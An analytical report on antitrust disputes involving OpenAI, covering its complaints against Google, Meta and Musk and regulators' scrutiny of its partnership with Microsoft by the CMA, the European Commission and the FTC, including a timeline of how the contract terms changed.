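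OpenAI's interest in buying Chrome is in tension with the rest of its case. If it had owned both the leading chatbot and the leading browser, it could have made its chatbot the default for a very large number of people, which is what it objects to when Google does it. OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025, so a well-funded lab can evidently build one, although it then has to persuade people to switch.

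### WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that use WhatsApp. They could still use AI for tasks such as taking restaurant orders, but not to offer a general-purpose chatbot. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to those already on the service, and it would have left Meta AI as the only general-purpose chatbot there. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, and OpenAI wrote in *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) that it would have much preferred to stay.

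OpenAI took the matter to the Italian competition authority, AGCM, which was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. OpenAI gave evidence five days after the change, joined the case in December and spoke at the hearing on 16 December. According to AGCM (2025), OpenAI had offered to help pay for the staff and infrastructure its chatbot required, but nothing came of the offer. The offer matters because Meta had publicly justified the ban by citing the burden chatbots put on its systems.

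The authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, as AGCM's *A576* (2025) announced. Meta let rival assistants back in March 2026 but charged a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. In June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms, and told it to keep those terms until the investigation ends. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes this as only its second such order under Regulation 1/2003, which sets out how the EU enforces its antitrust rules. Ribera said the order was urgent because competition "can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". Both orders are provisional, and when the Commission issued its order, it was still investigating whether Meta had broken the law.

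OpenAI could have survived the ban, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time and most of them reached it in other ways. Smaller companies in the Italian case had more to lose. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, started on messaging apps in April 2023 and had no app of its own until the following January. Poke, from an American start-up, works entirely inside messaging services.

### The British choice screen

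The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the CMA set rules for how Google behaves. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a choice screen on Android phones and in Chrome where people would pick their search provider.

OpenAI (2026) responded in March that chatbots with a search function should be on the list. It argued that it would be a bad outcome if Google could cite chatbots as its strongest competitors while the screen left them out. Google had used that argument in the American case. After Mehta's ruling, Mulholland (2025) wrote in *Read our statement on today’s decision in the case involving Google Search* that AI gives people "so many more ways to find information" and that "competition is intense". OpenAI also wants the screen to cover voice and image search, and Google to build the interfaces that rivals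 need.

Some of OpenAI's other requests would help it more than they would help competition. The CMA proposed to show about twelve providers, five chosen by popularity and seven at random. OpenAI wants all of them chosen by popularity, measured by recent usage and reassessed at least every six months. ChatGPT would then almost certainly get a place, while a new search company would lose its chance of a random one. OpenAI says popular services could otherwise end up below the part of the screen that people look at. That concern is reasonable, but the CMA could address it by showing the popular services first and keeping the random places.

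OpenAI also asked the CMA to let publishers withhold their content from all of Google's AI services. The rule would apply only to Google, so OpenAI could support it without giving up any data itself.

### Complaints by and against Elon Musk

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. On 6 April 2026, shortly before a trial over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in the letter that the suit sought more than $100 billion from OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Varghese reported for Reuters. Particle News' *OpenAI urges California and Delaware to probe Elon Musk for anti-competitive conduct* reports that Kwon also accused Musk of coordinating with Meta's chief executive,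 Mark Zuckerberg, and that California's attorney general was reviewing the letter. A jury rejected Musk's claim in May.

This is OpenAI's weakest complaint under competition law. American antitrust law generally protects the right to sue a rival unless the suit is a sham. OpenAI also said in an earlier court filing that Musk tried to recruit Zuckerberg for a bid to buy OpenAI but that Zuckerberg did not join, and a partnership that never formed can hardly have reduced competition.

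In August 2025 Musk's companies xAI and the social network X made their own competition complaint, suing Apple and OpenAI in Texas. They claimed that Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out other chatbots. Apple and OpenAI denied this and said their deal was never exclusive. Katz (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that on 14 September 2026 the judge dismissed the claims against Apple at the plaintiffs' request and left those against OpenAI in place. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement terms because they were not relevant to its case. The settlement does not establish whether the ChatGPT deal was lawful.

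The suit resembles OpenAI's own case against Google, since both concern a chatbot's privileged place on a phone. OpenAI can consistently defend its arrangement with Apple if it objects only to exclusive deals, but that is harder if it objects to pre-installation itself. Its proposed ban on "exclusive defaults, pre-installation, and self-preferencing deals" could be read either way.

### OpenAI's own size

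Soon after the Brussels meeting, a share sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, more than any other start-up. Mehta listed OpenAI among companies with "access to a lot of capital" and found that AI developers had "some success" making their own distribution deals, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI upended a historic antitrust case against Google*. AppleInsider's *OpenAI complains to EU that Apple, Microsoft, Google may hamper growth* points out that Apple itself offers ChatGPT to its users. Heise's *OpenAI sees itself at a competitive disadvantage* objects that OpenAI also tries to keep people on its own platform, for instance with a checkout inside ChatGPT and a social feed for its video app Sora.

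OpenAI can reply that competition law concerns control over things rivals need, and that even a large company may depend on others for them. Most people reach ChatGPT through devices and browsers that Apple, Google or Microsoft control. WhatsApp also offered access to ChatGPT, then gave it three months to leave the platform.

This defence will weaken if other businesses come to depend on ChatGPT to reach their customers. AGCM already describes it as the most widely used chatbot. OpenAI's proposal on data would apply to "legacy platforms" with information from "unrelated" products, which benefits OpenAI by leaving out ChatGPT's own conversations. A regulator who accepted OpenAI's reasoning might extend it to those conversations too.

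### Whether the complaints contradict the China argument

OpenAI told Washington that excessive rules would help China, then asked authorities in the US and Europe to impose obligations on large American companies. These positions are compatible because the state AI laws OpenAI opposed would apply to many developers regardless of their market position, while the measures it wants from competition authorities target companies that control access to a market. Someone can believe that state laws and Google's contracts both slow American AI.

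In the August newsletter, OpenAI argues that antitrust remedies would give the United States "an ecosystem" of AI champions instead of one, and that this is how American AI wins "this global race". It therefore rejects the idea that antitrust action holds the country back, at least when the action is against an incumbent. OpenAI would contradict itself if it also claimed that the race is a reason to spare large companies in general.

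This view has some historical support. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites IBM, which began selling software separately from its computers in 1969, partly to avoid further antitrust litigation. An independent software industry then grew quickly. The benefit in AI may be smaller, because the leading models already compete strongly. Mehta found that Google's models had no distinct advantage in quality, so the remedies may affect which American company gets the users more than they improve American AI.

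Some of OpenAI's requests fit its China argument badly. If Google chose to stop training on its data instead of sharing it, a leading American lab would have worse models without any rival gaining better ones. The Commission's WhatsApp order covers rival general-purpose assistants regardless of nationality, so a Chinese company such as DeepSeek could benefit too. In the Google case, by contrast, the Justice Department proposed to exclude competitors that posed a risk to national security. OpenAI had also asked Washington in March 2025 to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI companies. That request concerned copyright, but it still fits oddly with OpenAI's appeal to Brussels six months later.

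The proposed slowdown of 2026 added another difficulty. OpenAI had asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, while it was still calling for stricter treatment of Google. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. OpenAI can argue that safety justifies an exception, but American courts usually treat agreements between competitors more severely than the conduct of a single company.

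## Regulators' scrutiny of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

While OpenAI was asking competition authorities to act against larger companies, authorities in London, Brussels and Washington were examining its own partnership with Microsoft. The fullest public account of the deal is the British decision, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and a further undisclosed sum in October 2024. The total of more than $13 billion made it OpenAI's largest investor. At the beginning of 2025 the main terms were:

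- governance: Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly those that financial investors usually get. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and there was a cap on investors' profits.
- compute: Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier.
- technology: Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which OpenAI could also use itself. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.
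- revenue: each company paid the other a share of what it earned from OpenAI's technology.

### How a partnership can harm competition

Two companies can weaken competition without merging. The CMA worried mainly that Microsoft could restrict its rivals' access to OpenAI's models, a practice competition lawyers call foreclosure. Many customers then considered those models the best, so without them Amazon's cloud would become less attractive and a competitor to Microsoft Office would have a weaker AI assistant.

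Foreclosure is profitable for Microsoft only if enough customers switch to Azure. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so Microsoft would get $20 when a customer of a rival cloud spent $100 on OpenAI's models. Suppose, for illustration, that the models are available only on Azure and that each customer who moves there brings Microsoft another $40 in cloud profit. Microsoft loses $20 for each customer who doesn't move, so exclusivity is profitable if more than a third of them move. The threshold is higher if OpenAI's total sales fall, because Microsoft would also lose money as an investor.

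The CMA's evidence on whether Microsoft would gain from foreclosure was mixed. In a separate study of cloud services, it had provisionally found that access to AI models was not yet a strong reason for customers to choose one cloud over another. If few customers would switch clouds to get access to a model, Microsoft would gain little from foreclosure.

A partnership can also remove a competitor if the investor stops developing its own product. *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reports that this concerned the FTC. Microsoft had worked on AI for more than two decades, but its projects were scattered and Nadella was dissatisfied with the results. It cut back its own efforts after investing in OpenAI. Microsoft could reasonably argue that competition loses little when a company drops a failing project. However, Microsoft could have kept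 pressure on OpenAI's prices if it had its own models, and it had the money to try again.

### What the CMA could review

The CMA can review a deal under merger law only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control. UK law recognises three levels of control:

- material influence: the ability to affect a company's policy without deciding it
- de facto control: the ability to decide its policy in practice without a majority of votes
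- de jure control: a controlling interest, normally a majority of votes

Policy here means how a company behaves in its markets, including its strategy and commercial goals. A move from one level of control to a higher one counts as a new merger. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two companies together must have a large enough share of supply. The CMA can refer the deal for an in-depth investigation within four months of the deal taking place or its main facts becoming known, whichever is later.

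Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA agreed, but the time limit for reviewing that step had passed years earlier, so the admission did Microsoft little harm in the merger case. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreements in February 2023, and the CMA again declined to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new terms did not change that.

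The CMA opened its case because of events at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research lab, and most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him there. On 21 November OpenAI's management announced that he would return and that most of the board would change. The CMA thought that Microsoft might have gained de facto control of OpenAI, and asked for comments on 8 December. The timeline in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that it gathered evidence for 15 months, but that the formal inquiry lasted only from 4 to 5 March 2025.

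### Why the CMA found no de facto control

The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the November events. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to the partnership and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new directors, though Microsoft's view was not decisive.

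This reasoning is persuasive but incomplete. Microsoft's job offers would have achieved little if the staff had sided with the board, but no other company could have made the same offer. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there quickly. An argument for de facto control would have had to rest on the combination of the job offers, the licence and the supply of computing.

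The CMA examined money, compute and intellectual property separately and then together. On money, it found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" on OpenAI's commercial policy. This influence had limits by 2025. Microsoft had gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and given it up in July 2024. The board had grown from four members to ten, and in October 2024 OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion, much of it from other investors, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks.

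The evidence on compute was the most serious for Microsoft. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI by controlling its supply. It also found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies on other clouds, but it redacted the details in the published text. On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft had replaced most of its exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity. Microsoft remained the only supplier of compute for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. The CMA still saw a "high degree of influence", but gave the January change particular weight in its overall conclusion.

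The CMA gave examples on both sides when it considered intellectual property and commercial rights. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems not to have objected. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT Enterprise, aimed at Microsoft's business customers, and added features for Google Drive.

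The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's policy but could not determine it. The CMA therefore found that there was no new merger and that it had no jurisdiction. It did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition, and wrote that its conclusion "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". It also assessed the partnership "in its current form", so the decision is weak evidence about how much control Microsoft had in 2023, when it was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute.

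The CMA can investigate a company for strategic market status without a merger, as it did with Google. Soon after the decision, *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the London law firm Macfarlanes, suggested that the CMA might return to AI through such an investigation of cloud services. In October 2026 the CMA was examining Microsoft's business software over concerns that customers find it too hard to switch, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*.

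The European Commission had reached a similar result earlier. In January 2024 it began checking whether it could review the investment under EU merger rules. That June, Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. EU merger law requires "decisive influence", so the material influence that Microsoft admitted in the UK case would not have been enough. Vestager said the Commission was still asking how the exclusivity clauses affected competitors, a question it could pursue under ordinary antitrust law.

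### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI at first denied more than Microsoft did, telling the CMA in December 2023 and May 2024 that Microsoft had neither de facto control nor material influence over it. OpenAI stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources.

On 23 September 2024 OpenAI made a very different submission, about Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs". The CMA redacted the names of the inputs and the words describing Microsoft's hold over them. The inputs may include money, compute and intellectual property, since the CMA built its assessment around these, but that is a guess. OpenAI gave examples of how Microsoft had used these "potential levers". It also said it wanted to honour the commercial bargain Microsoft struck when it first invested.

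The companies also changed their accounts of the contract's consent provisions. The CMA contrasted what both initially said about these provisions with "numerous instances" in their internal documents. The details are again missing, but the provisions probably mattered more in practice than the companies had first suggested.

OpenAI's interests changed between 2023 and October 2024. In 2023 a finding of no influence would have ended the inquiry. By autumn 2024 OpenAI was planning to restructure, and an open investigation could help it negotiate with Microsoft. In October it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to increase its influence by using a contractual right that the CMA did not name. OpenAI's interest in the outcome does not make this account false, and the CMA's findings on compute broadly support it.

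### The FTC's staff study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information on three partnerships: Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a general study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September, and FTC staff published their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on 17 January 2025.

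Staff found that all three partnerships involved what they called circular spending, in which the AI developer commits to spending much of the investment on the investor's cloud. If a cloud company invests $10 billion and gets $8 billion back as revenue for compute that costs it $5 billion to supply, its net outlay is $7 billion. An investor without a cloud business would spend the full $10 billion, so the arrangement gives large cloud companies an advantage in funding AI labs. One cloud company also noted that its risk was limited because it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself.

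At least one developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, and could not release a new model itself before offering it there. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power. Staff removed the companies' names, so it is unclear which of these examples concern Microsoft.

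The final part of the study lists areas to watch, noting that the partnerships might leave other developers with less compute and talent, make it costly for labs to change clouds, and give cloud companies confidential information they could use to build competing models. Staff did not assess whether any of this had happened or whether anyone had broken the law.

All five commissioners voted to publish the study, but they disagreed about this part. Khan said that the partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", according to the FTC's announcement. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip that part or read it with "tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions. Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, joined him. Their criticism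 is partly fair because staff had not gathered evidence from rivals or customers, although staff had acknowledged this.

### The FTC's investigation of Microsoft

The FTC has a separate investigation of Microsoft that could lead to a lawsuit. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reported in November that the FTC had opened it after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners. FTC Chair Lina Khan personally approved the demand for documents, which covers Microsoft's AI operations as far back as 2016. About a third of the questions concern AI, and most of the others concern software licensing.

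Nylen and colleagues report that the FTC was also examining whether Microsoft structured its investment as a partnership to avoid a merger review. Microsoft did not notify competition authorities in advance. Under American rules, a company buying an interest in a limited liability company generally has to notify authorities only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the company dissolves. Press reports in 2023 put Microsoft's eventual share of OpenAI's profits at 49%. Companies may lawfully design deals to stay below the threshold unless their purpose is to avoid notification, though a share just below it may look suspicious.

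The investigation continued after Trump took office and made Ferguson chair of the FTC. By February 2026 the agency had sent demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It wanted evidence on whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder or more expensive to use on rival clouds, and how it bundles AI and security software with those products. These questions resemble the Justice Department's 1990s case over Microsoft's bundling of its browser with Windows.

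In June 2026 the FTC had still not decided whether to sue. *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner, 2026) quotes William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, who thought such requests usually belong to the earlier stages of an investigation. The commission then had two members, both Republicans, who could end the case without announcing it. Microsoft said it was cooperating fully and that its practices promote competition.

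In September 2026, the FTC had reportedly opened another inquiry, into possible risks to consumers from OpenAI and Anthropic (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). Consumer protection law covers unfair or deceptive treatment of customers, so this inquiry is distinct from the antitrust investigation of Microsoft.

### How the deal loosened

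The January 2025 change allowed OpenAI to pursue the Stargate data centres but did not settle its differences with Microsoft. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, which could have included asking federal regulators to review the contract. The companies were negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring and disagreed about Microsoft's access to the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI wanted to buy. They responded to the report with a joint statement saying that talks were continuing and they were optimistic. OpenAI never made the accusation publicly.

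Microsoft and OpenAI settled OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and Microsoft received about 27% of it. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI said it also gained the right to develop some products with other companies.

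Under the same agreement, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI". The word "now" implies that the earlier contract restricted Microsoft from doing so. This is relevant to the FTC's concern about Microsoft's own AI work, because a promise to OpenAI not to compete would be harder to defend than a decision by Microsoft alone to drop a project. A restriction could still be lawful if the partnership reasonably needed it, for instance to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology to overtake OpenAI.

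In April 2026 the companies ended the remaining exclusivity, as OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* explains. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue.

| Term | Before 21 January 2025 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of compute | Microsoft only | First refusal for Microsoft on most new capacity | No first refusal | Azure remains the primary cloud |
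| Sale of OpenAI's products | Azure only | API on Azure only | API products on Azure only, others on any cloud | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive | Exclusive | Exclusive, extended to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Shared revenue | Both companies pay | Both companies pay | Until experts confirm that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap |

### Regulators or compute

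Of the changes to the partnership, regulators probably had the most influence on Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, when several authorities were examining the partnership. The January 2025 change to the companies' compute agreement also helped Microsoft with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The law firm Macfarlanes raises the possibility that the companies changed terms in response to the CMA's investigation.

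But OpenAI also badly needed more compute. The CMA itself attributed the January change to OpenAI's demand, and Microsoft had told investors the previous July that it was short of AI capacity. A supplier that cannot meet a customer's needs has little reason to insist on exclusivity, particularly if the customer keeps buying as much as the supplier can deliver.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their deal further in October 2025, even though both the CMA and the European Commission had already closed their merger reviews. Within a week, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of compute from Amazon. Sales were probably the main motive for the changes in April 2026, since many potential customers already used other clouds. According to w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, emphasised that its products would be "available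 across all clouds".

The FTC's investigation was open throughout, so regulatory pressure may have contributed to all of these changes. The investigation may also have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position, because it is riskier to refuse a partner that can complain to an active investigator. But ending exclusivity did not remove Microsoft's main antitrust risk, because most of the FTC's questions concern Windows, Office and other software, which the new terms do not affect.

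### References to China

The published text of the CMA's decision does not mention China, even in its summaries of the two companies' arguments. Microsoft relied on its limited contractual rights and on examples of OpenAI's independence. The CMA removed many passages as commercially confidential, but an argument about competition between countries is very unlikely to have been removed for that reason. Macfarlanes thought a full review would have revived a debate about investment and innovation in the UK, but it does not mention China either.

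In Washington, the two Republican commissioners came closest to making the race argument when the FTC published its staff study, two weeks after Smith's essay. Holyoak (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the agency should act carefully "to keep America first when it comes to AI". Ferguson warned that rushing to regulate AI could drive its development to "foreign states hostile to our national interests", without naming any. He did not apply this warning to antitrust enforcement, and wrote in the same paragraph that the FTC must ensure large technology companies do not control AI innovators in order to weaken a competitive threat.
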